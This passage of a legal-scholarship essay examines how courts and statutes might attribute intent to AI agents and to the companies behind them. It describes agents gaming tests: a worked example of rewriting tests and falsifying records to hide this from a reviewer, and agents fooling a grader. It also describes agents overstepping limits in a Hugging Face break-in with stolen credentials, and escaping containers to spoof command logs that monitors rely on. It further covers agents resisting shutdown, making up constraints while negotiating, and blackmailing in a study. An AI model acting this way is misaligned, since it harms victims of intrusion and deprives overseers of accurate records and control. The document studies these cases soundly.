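A system could meet the test in tort but fail it in criminal law, which Gervais and Nay regard as an advantage. They reject both legal personhood for AI and machine guilt, so they place responsibility on the humans and companies behind the system in either case.

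The agent's autonomy and persistence bear on whether it deleted the records on purpose, but the opacity of its workings and its owner's decision to use it in a hospital instead of a game studio do not. Those last two factors are reasons to make the company pay. If "intentional" comes to mean that a court has good reasons to impose liability, intent can no longer be one of those reasons. This would cause problems where something else also depends on the label, such as punitive damages or insurance cover.

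Gervais and Nay can answer that the law already extends intent beyond what a person actually knew or meant. Someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth counts as knowing it, and someone who shoots at one person and hits another counts as having intended to hit the second. But both doctrines start from an actual mental state, such as a strong suspicion or an intention to shoot somebody. Opacity and deployment context provide no comparable mental state.

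### What fifty persistent trials can show

Gervais and Nay support the persistence factor with an experiment. They gave an AI agent an ordinary programming job, building a small server with a login check, and sabotaged the job while the agent worked, using missing software, blocked file permissions, conflicting network ports and a corrupted configuration. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures.

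The agent almost never just repeated a failed command, and tried other methods instead. It finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once, apparently because small fixes would not work and it had to start again with a different approach, such as another programming language. It gave up in some trials but never switched to a different objective, so the rate of "goal drift" was zero.

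Courts infer purpose from behavior like this. A man who tries the front door, then the back door, and then climbs through a window meant to enter the house. So the experiment is decent evidence that the agent's behavior was directed at building the server.

This example is hardly evidence about harmful intent. The user had assigned the goal and wanted the agent to reach it. The job had no victim and no obvious rule to break, so no outcome could have shown whether the agent would harm somebody to finish. When the agent gave up, it acknowledged what had blocked it, which is what a developer would want and what the ExploitGym agents mostly failed to do. Persistence is also common in systems to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a car's navigation system, which keeps routing to the same destination however many roads are closed.

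If the trials were independent, finding no drift in 50 of them is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true drift rate of up to about 6 percent. The result also calls for caution because Gervais and Nay had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, design, run and provisionally score the experiments with minimal human steering.

In the case of the deleted records, persistence would help explain why an agent with a full disk looks for something to delete. But a court could not infer from persistence alone whether the agent had noticed whose records they were, which is the difference between the upper and lower rows of the table. A more informative experiment would offer the agent a harmful shortcut and record whether the agent took it only when doing so helped.

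In Gervais and Nay's other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software license in 100 sessions, one trying to keep the price down and the other to raise it. The agents regularly made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A false statement made to get a better price is deception used as a means, which is closer to what lawyers look for in intent, although the law tolerates a good deal of bluffing by human negotiators.

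The persistence result is more useful as evidence about people. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and Gervais and Nay argue that if a company knows that agents keep working around obstacles to reach a goal, it cannot easily call the resulting harm a freak event. That seems right, provided a prosecutor can show that the particular defendant knew this.

### Whether the system itself could be guilty

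*Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that an intention consists largely of a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. If that is right, the premise that AI systems have no intentions is weaker than it looks, because someone can doubt that an AI system feels anything and still accept that it has this kind of intention, often called functional intent. The article also treats reasoning traces as evidence, comparable to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why.

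Abbott and Sarch suggest what purpose, knowledge and recklessness might mean for an AI system. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that someone who intends a result guides their conduct toward it, watches for signs of success or failure, and adjusts. An AI system would have purpose if it guided its behavior toward a result in this way, either as an end or as a means to something else. It would have knowledge if it behaved in enough ways as if the result were practically certain, for instance by saying so when asked and by changing its plans if it learned otherwise. The test for recklessness would be the same, but with a lower probability. Computer scientists have since formalized similar ideas mathematically.

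Guilt also requires culpability. Abbott and Sarch rely on a widely held theory that people are criminally culpable for conduct that shows insufficient regard for legally protected interests, whatever they privately felt. A corporation can also show insufficient regard. If its employees report that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and it carries on as before, it has given too little weight to the townspeople's health. An AI system might be culpable in the same way if it can take human interests and legal requirements into account but acts as if they counted for little.

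Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, reach a similar view by another route. They split the mental element into awareness and intention. They consider a system aware of a situation if it can take in data, combine the data into a picture of the situation, and predict what will happen next. Some AI systems can do all three. For intention, they use a program design that stores beliefs, goals and adopted plans. The program's intention is its adopted plan, which an engineer could in principle look up.

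That was a reasonable model in 2019, but today's agents are built differently. A language model has no labeled store of plans to inspect, and its reasoning trace, the nearest thing to one, may leave out what drove the action. Lagioia and Sartor foresaw some of this, warning that a system may misreport its own states. As a fallback, they suggest courts presume that a system acting with full awareness intended any highly likely results it could have anticipated. The awareness requirement makes this presumption narrower than Ayres and Balkin's.

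Even a system with awareness and intentions might be unfit for blame because it doesn't care about right and wrong. Lagioia and Sartor compare such a system to a "partial psychopath", a person who understands rules and penalties but has no moral motive for obeying. Courts generally hold such people responsible. Some scholars think this is unfair, but Lagioia and Sartor answer that the unfairness depends on fundamental rights, which AI systems presumably lack. They conclude that an AI system could be criminally responsible without moral motivation, and that the decision to make it liable should depend on whether liability would deter.

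The comparison with a psychopath fails for deterrence, because prison would make a psychopath's life worse, but an agent's run ends with its task whatever a court does later. The ExploitGym agents did respond to an expected penalty, but mainly by trying to fool the grader. Human criminals hide things too, so this doesn't prove that deterrence is impossible, but it suggests that agents threatened with a penalty could learn to hide misbehavior as easily as they learn to comply.

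Abbott and Sarch give two answers to the objection that nobody can really punish a program. Destroying or disabling it might set back its interests in a thin sense, much as drought is bad for a plant. Or a court could convict it without punishing it, to mark publicly that a wrong had occurred. Neither answer is very persuasive, and Abbott and Sarch decide against punishing AI. They think it would require radical legal changes and could lead people to grant AI systems rights, while modest changes to the criminal law for humans and wider civil liability would achieve much the same. Gervais and Nay add that the developer or user would end up paying any financial penalty anyway.

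A better reason to consider a system's state of mind is that it helps show what needs to be fixed, whether or not the system can be guilty. Lagioia and Sartor imagine two medical robots that each kill a patient with a drug. One has no information about the patient's allergy, while the other has the information and gives the drug anyway, perhaps to avoid the cost of treatment. Better information would help the first robot, but the second robot's designers would have to change what it is prepared to do. An investigator who recorded both deaths as malfunctions would miss this difference, as would a court that asked only whether the manufacturer had been careful.

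### Statutes that ask what a human would have been guilty of

Legislators have written about AI wrongdoing without deciding whether AI has a mind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It requires the biggest developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

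The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, including conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". That phrase helps determine which risks a developer must plan for and report. It isn't used to convict the model, and nobody has to show that the model had a guilty mind.

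A human who causes a death may have committed murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, depending on their state of mind. To apply the clause, somebody must therefore decide what state of mind to give the imaginary human. The obvious evidence is how the model behaved and what it wrote, so functional intent still matters. This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because the clause lists them outright instead of comparing them to human crimes. It would cover the kind of conduct seen in the attack on Hugging Face, whatever the agents' intent. Nothing published about that attack, however, suggests harm on the scale the definition requires.

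*Law-Following AI* describes a more thorough solution, in which offenses written for AI agents would have no mental element. An agent would commit such an offense if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wiley describes a clause on AI conduct without human oversight that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault or theft if a human committed it. The final version also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million to match California's cap, according to Morrison Foerster's *New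 York Amends the RAISE Act*.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or other harm, but developers must also report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. New York's definition, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, uses nearly the same words.

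The duty applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably would not cover the agents that falsified their records there. The falsifications were small and aimed at a check that did not exist, so it is less clear that they subverted any real control or made a catastrophe materially more likely.

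The "to" in "to subvert" also matters because it describes a purpose. The false denial about a removed monitor in October 2026 would count only if the agent made it to keep the monitor off. SB 53 does not mention a model's intent, but a developer deciding whether to report such a case would have to judge that intent within 15 days.

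## Testing whether an AI system intended what it did

A developer with 15 days to decide whether its model deceived someone on purpose needs a way to test for intent. Computer scientists have proposed several. Most start from the idea that an agent acted to bring about an outcome if it would have had no reason to act that way had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

### If it would have happened anyway

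*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses this idea mathematically. It represents the agent's own view of the world in three parts. Causal models describe how one thing affects another, probabilities express how likely the agent thinks each model is, and a utility function assigns a number to how much the agent values each possible outcome. The paper assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by those probabilities.

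Call the agent's action a, its expected utility EU(a), and a set of outcomes O. The agent acted in order to affect O if, for some alternative action a′,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it).

The inequality means that if the outcomes in O were guaranteed whatever the agent did, some alternative in the "reference set" of things it could have done instead would be at least as good as what it did. O can contain several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons. A bomber who wants two people dead might still plant the bomb if one of them were sure to die anyway, so the test has to treat both deaths as guaranteed at once. O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. Otherwise any side effect could be added to O and counted as intended.

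The test so far identifies only what the agent was trying to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the best result it thought possible.

That addition causes trouble, as Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out. Imagine a video app whose algorithm gains whenever the user keeps watching. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the 2018 definition, that is the only way of "watching" the algorithm intends. Ward and colleagues instead tie intention to particular outcomes in particular settings, where a setting is one way that facts outside the agent's control might stand. Their condition, slightly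 simplified, is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in settings W as π would have left it].

Here π is the policy the agent followed, π̂ is another it could have followed, and E[U] is expected utility. Y is the set of outcomes, and both Y and W must be minimal. This definition implies that an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

### Rewriting the tests

Suppose a coding agent has to get a program to pass a set of tests, and it assigns a value of 10 to passing. An honest fix has a 0.3 probability of passing, so its expected value is 3. Rewriting the tests guarantees a pass but subtracts 1, so its expected value is 9, though the product stays broken. The agent assigns no value to a working product, so it rewrites the tests.

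| Option | Value as things stand | Value if a pass is guaranteed | Value if a broken product is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Rewrite the tests | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If a pass were guaranteed, the honest fix would be the better option, so the agent rewrote the tests in order to pass. Guaranteeing a broken product would change nothing, assuming it doesn't affect the chance of passing, so the breakage was a side effect. Guaranteeing both would also raise the honest fix to 10, but guaranteeing the pass alone is enough to do that, so under the minimality rule the breakage doesn't count as intended.

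The settings produce an odd result if these are the agent's only two options. In the 30 percent of cases where the honest fix would have worked, the agent would have passed either way, so under Ward and colleagues' definition it did not intentionally cause the pass. Yet the agent couldn't tell which case it was in, and a court would care more about what it was trying to do.

Suppose a reviewer reads the record of changes and rejects any pass that came from rewritten tests. Rewriting the tests openly subtracts 1 and gains nothing, for a value of −1. Rewriting them and falsifying the record subtracts 2 but gains the pass, for a value of 8, so the agent falsifies the record. If the reviewer were certain to miss the change, rewriting openly would have a value of 9, and the agent would do that instead. The agent therefore falsified the record to keep the reviewer from noticing, and it intended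 this concealment as a means to the pass.

The ExploitGym agents were in a similar position. They could compute a correct flag but held it back because they expected a grader to check how they had got it. There was no such check, but that doesn't matter because the definitions use the agent's beliefs.

### Choices the modeler makes

Concealment counts as intended only if the reference set includes "rewrite openly". If the honest fix were the only alternative, its value would stay at 3 even if the reviewer were certain to miss the change, and the concealment would look like a side effect.

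Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognize that the choice of alternatives matters. In one of their examples, someone can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves one. He intended to spare his shoes if the alternatives include saving two, but not if the only alternative is doing nothing. They therefore suggest that the reference set may need to include what society regards as the right thing to do. By that reasoning, the analysis of an agent that cheats in secret should include both an honest option and an open one.

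The choice of variables can also change the answer. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they count as intending to kill him. A lawyer could similarly make the coding agent's breakage count as intended by treating "the tests miss the fault" and "the product is broken" as a single outcome.

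Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate for two events when the agent cannot imagine one without the other. This rule is sensible, but before doing any calculation, someone must find out which events the agent could tell apart.

### Side effects the agent saw coming

The tests so far cover only what an agent wants, as an end or as a means. The law often also counts side effects as intended if the person was practically certain they would follow.

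Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, used criminal law to write definitions that cover this ground:

- **Direct intent.** The agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who hits with a very long shot still intended to kill.
- **Means-end intent.** The agent caused something that was necessary for a result it directly intended.
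- **Oblique intent.** The agent intended one result and was almost certain that another would follow, either from the action itself or from the success of its plan.

The last phrase covers someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may well fail, but the bomber still counts as intending the passengers' deaths because they are almost certain if the plan works.

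Under these definitions, the coding agent directly intends the pass and intends the concealment as a means to it. It obliquely intends the breakage if it was almost certain the breakage would happen, but not if it only suspected so.

However, Ashton's definition of direct intent has a clause that could erase this distinction. It lets us infer that an agent aimed at a result whenever the agent could foresee that an available alternative was less likely to cause it. Read literally, the clause implies that the agent aimed at the broken product, because an honest fix was less likely to leave it broken. It would also turn almost any foreseen side effect into an aim. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when, for example, someone aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But the inference is strong in that case because people rarely shoot someone in the head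 for any purpose other than killing them. Rewriting the tests has an obvious purpose other than breaking the product, so the clause should probably apply only when no other aim explains the choice.

### What a reasoning trace can prove

In the worked example, the agent's values, beliefs and options were given. With a real agent, someone has to discover them, and the obvious place to look is its reasoning trace, especially if the agent wrote there that it was crossing a limit.

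However, traces can omit factors that influenced a model's behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the model's answer but did not always appear in the trace. Training can make this problem worse, as it did for the coding agents in Baker and colleagues' monitoring experiment.

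Traces can also be hard to interpret. One agent in the Hugging Face attack considered keeping a technique off the message board "to avoid swarm and service patch". METR thought the agent might have been worried that humans would notice and fix the flaw, but could not be sure what the phrase meant. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

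The record of what an agent did is no more reliable. METR found falsified commands in at least 96 transcripts, the roughly 7 percent mentioned earlier. The agents had broken out of the container they worked in and interfered with the process that handled their commands. In one test, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". By July 11, the agents could make the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

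The agents made little effort to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they thought the grader would not read it. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one wrote. Their reasoning traces are therefore probably better evidence of intent than their recorded actions. For the same reason, agents might be less candid in their traces if they expected investigators to read them.

Someone must then read it all, and METR had to delegate much of that work to AI. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the label "isolated diagnostics". The AI-written summary of the incident did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second model check the summary, and its response was that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. A company relying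 on either model could have missed some of the clearest evidence of deception in the case.

### Changing one thing and running it again

An investigator can sometimes avoid relying on an agent's account of itself by running it again with one condition changed. Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioral definition of intention. Let M be the situation and Γ(M) the policy the agent adopts in it. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if

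Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed as before),

with Y again minimal. For the coding agent, an experimenter could announce that the program will pass whatever happens and see whether the agent still rewrites the tests. Nobody has to know what a pass is worth to it.

Ward and colleagues apply this method to the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the end of the level. The agent kept running when experimenters put the coin right in front of it, so reaching the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. They also applied the method to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that it gave its first answer in order to get the user medical help.

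The method can also misidentify a model's intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the experimenters meant to change only what the user already knew, but the added sentence changed something else as well.

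They prove that the behavioral definition matches the one based on beliefs and utility if the agent chooses the best available policy in every altered situation and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 came close to meeting these conditions, but concede that it is unclear how well language models meet them. The ExploitGym agents were also mistaken about how the test worked, and an experimenter who didn't know that could easily misinterpret the results of a rerun.

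For the Hugging Face attack, the obvious experiment would be to give agents the scorer's source code and see whether they still broke in. Something slightly similar happened during the attack itself. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs it had to exploit, and when other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, and METR notes that it may just have run out of budget.

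A proper rerun would be difficult. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Someone would also have to recreate a message board with hundreds of active agents, then repeat the exercise often enough to separate a real effect from chance. An agent that recognizes a rerun as a test may behave differently.

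### Looking inside

In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, the trial judge told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and see his intent. Ashton argues that algorithms are different, because an investigator with access to one can examine its inner workings. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents.

Ideally, such an examination would show whether the coding agent represented the broken product when it rewrote the tests. Current evidence, such as Vaid's readings from a small open model, is far less precise. Even a clear reading would show only that the information was present. To show that the information affected the decision, a researcher would have to alter the activity representing it and see whether the behavior changed.

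Some systems may contain no prediction for a test to find. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, without learning a model of how the world works. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such an agent can still act intentionally. People do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. They also cite the legal philosopher Antony Duff, whose definition of intention doesn't require planning: a person acts with the intention of causing a result if they want it, believe the act might cause it, and act because of that belief.

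Intention does require belief, though, and it is hard to say what an agent believes if it only matches situations to actions. The argument still shows that an investigator who finds no plan inside a model should not conclude that the model intended nothing.

### The lesson of the chimpanzees

Many researchers think this line of inquiry credits models with too much. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and some scientists thought they would soon be talking with animals. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a request for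 an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in studies of scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, don't specify what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes the model has a mind. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves. In another, a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

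Summerfield and colleagues are especially doubtful about reports that models resist being shut down. In a typical experiment, a model is told to finish a set of problems and then told to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, the reason may only be that the two instructions conflict. They suggest that a model might behave just as inconsistently if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Researchers at Google DeepMind also interpret shutdown resistance as confusion over which instruction takes priority. When they told models plainly that shutting down took priority, the resistance disappeared.

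That is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but it does not make the resistance accidental. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. The robot does not want to survive for its own sake, but it intends to stay on because it cannot fetch the coffee otherwise. Similarly, a model that disables a shutdown command to finish its problems intends to disable it. If the model was confused about its priorities, it may have had reason to think this was allowed, but that is a separate question from whether it intended the act. In some trials, models overrode the command even though their instructions explicitly told them not to.

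Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison is a strong reason not to predict a model's general behavior from one invented scenario. It is less helpful for judging a particular act, because an actor who robs a real bank while in character still commits robbery.

Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of agents took part, the company they attacked was real, and nobody had written a scenario in which breaking in was the only way to succeed. Vaid's later experiments included the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

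But other criticisms apply to the attack as well. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the traces, many of which an AI system had selected. METR's count of the agents' motives also has no comparison group, so it is unclear how often agents that stayed out of the attack had the same motives. Training may also explain some of the cooperation. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some may have treated messages on the board as instructions. That might explain why an agent joined the attack, but not why it did so after writing that the attack was out of bounds.

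### What jurors might make of it

Jurors at trial might have to decide what an AI system was trying to do, and they would probably not use a formula. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge advised judges not to elaborate on what intent means and to leave it to the jury's "good sense". American jurors often get a definition, but they still have to apply it.

Experiments suggest that many people would readily attribute a guilty mind to a machine. In 2021 the philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave people a story in which a human, a group or an AI-driven robot knowingly risked serious harm. People attributed similar mental states to all three and blamed them to a similar degree. They could also say that the robot "knew" of the risk only metaphorically, but they were generally unwilling to do so. Unexpectedly, people blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't, possibly because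 the harm made them look for a human to hold responsible.

Deception seems to work similarly. Ashton and Franklin report that Kneer found lay people comfortable calling an algorithm's behavior deceptive, although the everyday idea of deception includes intending someone to believe something false. In their own experiments, then unpublished, Ashton and Franklin found only small differences in how people ascribe intent to humans and to algorithms.

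Jurors may also disagree with the formal tests about side effects. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who hears that a profitable project will harm the environment, says he does not care about the environment, and approves the project. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the project would help the environment instead, most said he did not help it intentionally. The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, and under Ward and colleagues' test both effects are unintended.

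If people judge AI systems the same way, many jurors would say that the coding agent broke the product on purpose. But those experiments used short stories that stated what the character knew. At a trial, jurors would hear experts argue over what a trace meant, and nobody knows how much that would change their answers.

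## When a company is held to have intended what its AI did

Even if jurors decide that an AI agent broke something on purpose, the defendant will be a company or someone who works there. A prosecutor or plaintiff who needs to prove intent can try to show that people at the company had the required state of mind when they designed, ran or supervised the agent. Or they can ask the court to treat the agent's conduct, and perhaps its functional intent, as the company's own, as courts do with employees.

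Both attempts can fail. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave an innocent instruction, and the developer sold a general-purpose product. Mukherjee and Chang also warn that blame may fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

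### Intent in the design

When a program does what a person built it to do, that person generally intended the act. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, for spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. His software placed large orders to move the price toward a small order on the other side of the market, then canceled the large ones within a fraction of a second. On one exchange, about 36 percent of his small orders went through, compared with less than 0.1 percent of his large ones.

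Coscia did not decide on each cancellation, but the programmer he had hired testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy and that the software was designed to keep them from being filled. The jury could infer from that design what Coscia meant to happen every time the software ran.

This reasoning works only if somebody chose the behavior. OpenAI asked its agents to carry out break-ins, but only against assigned programs, and its instructions ruled out other routes. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), some legal experts say that a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

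The closest thing to a design choice here is that training rewarded an agent for copying the software it was supposed to recreate. If someone at OpenAI noticed that reward and deliberately kept it, a prosecutor could argue that the company chose to produce agents that get around restrictions, but that choice would still be very different from choosing to attack Hugging Face.

### What the programmer knew

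*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, was a contract case about knowledge. B2C2 traded by computer on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange with almost no orders. B2C2's software used a price its programmer had set for such conditions, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

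Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had been watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected anyone who accepted the fallback price to be mistaken, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

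The majority relied on the fact that B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs. It makes sense to look at what the programmer knew in such a case, because the program's behavior is settled once the programmer finishes. A language model has no single programmer, and the most incriminating knowledge in the Hugging Face attack arose while the agents were running. No one at OpenAI could have known in advance which stolen credentials would work, or that an agent would write that Hugging Face was off limits and then carry on.

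American contract law avoids some of this difficulty. Gervais and Nay point out that statutes on electronic contracts let software form a binding agreement without human review, and that the intent comes from the decision to deploy the software. A company that deploys a purchasing agent intends to buy things, even if it has no particular purchase in mind. But OpenAI's decision to run a hacking test doesn't establish a comparable intent to break into outsiders' computers.

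### Adding up what employees knew, and choosing not to know

A court may treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and other employees knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

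Some OpenAI staff had seen the warning signs of late May, others had seen those of June 27, and others presumably knew that the filters were off. Added together, this amounts to knowledge that agents with unusual hacking ability were reaching places they were not supposed to reach. It doesn't amount to knowledge that they would break into Hugging Face, because no employee had the information that would have shown this.

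Courts are also wary of building intent this way. The jurors in the bank case could add up what employees knew, but they had to find willfulness separately, either in an employee or in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. In 2010 another federal appeals court rejected adding up knowledge in a case about false claims against the government, because it would let a jury find a guilty state of mind in a company where every employee was innocent.

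A company may also deliberately avoid learning the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that this willful blindness was equivalent to knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

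OpenAI's failure to monitor reasoning traces during the test probably doesn't meet either requirement. Leaving the monitor off may have been careless, but that is different from turning it off because of what it might find. The staff who responded on June 27 looked into the activity rather than avoiding the facts. The argument would be stronger if internal messages showed that someone expected bad news from a monitor and kept it off for that reason.

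### Hallevy's three models

In a 2010 article, the criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to deal with crimes committed through AI, and many later writers have started from them.

In the first, a human uses the AI system as an innocent agent, like an adult who sends a small child to steal. The human is as guilty as if they had committed the crime themselves. This covers a criminal who tells an AI agent to rob a bank's customers, but not a company that wanted no crime.

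The second borrows from the law on accomplices. In Hallevy's example, a human pilot tries to abort a mission because of bad weather, and the automatic pilot treats him as a threat to the mission and kills him. The programmers did not want anyone to die, but Hallevy would hold them liable if the death was a natural and probable consequence of what they built. If they had been planning another crime, he would treat them as having intended the killing too. Otherwise, they would be guilty only of offenses for which negligence is enough. That leaves a large gap in liability for hacking, because the federal statute contains no offense of negligent access.

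Under the third model, the AI system itself is guilty. Blaming and punishing a machine raises problems of its own, and convicting the system would not by itself show that the company that owns it intended anything. The conviction would help a case against the company only if the system counted as one of the company's own people.

### Algorithms as employees

Courts usually convict a corporation on the basis of its employees' conduct. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held a corporation criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly to benefit it. They attribute the employee's intent to the corporation, even if the directors knew nothing about what the employee did.

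When a company replaces the employee with an AI agent, that route may not be available. A corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees" (Mondaq, *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*), and the agent isn't an employee. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis sees this as a loophole that rewards companies for automating. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes treating an algorithm as a corporation's employee if the corporation substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's crimes and torts as it would for a human employee's.

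OpenAI would probably count as the employer of the ExploitGym agents. It built them, set their tasks, could shut them off, and ran the test for its own benefit. It lost track of what they were doing, as employers also do with human staff, but courts ask mainly whether the employer had the right to control how the work was done.

Diamantis's proposal still needs a way to decide what the algorithm intended. If a human employee takes a customer's money by mistake, neither the employee nor the employer has committed theft. So anyone who adopts the proposal must accept something like functional intent, and then prove it from the kind of evidence that METR struggled to interpret.

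### When an agent is off the job

If an AI agent is like an employee, the company using it also gets an employer's defenses. The most important is in section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that courts often follow. Under that section, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and conduct under the employer's control. It doesn't cover an act within "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

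An AI agent assigned to cut a company's shipping costs might break into a carrier's booking system and give the company a discount. A human employee who did this would be committing a crime to serve the employer, and the employer would be liable. In a case of specification gaming, the agent might instead break in to alter invoices so that its cost report looks better, though the company saves nothing. The company gains little from this, but the agent is still doing its assigned work, even if badly and dishonestly, and a court would probably treat the break-in as within the scope of its job.

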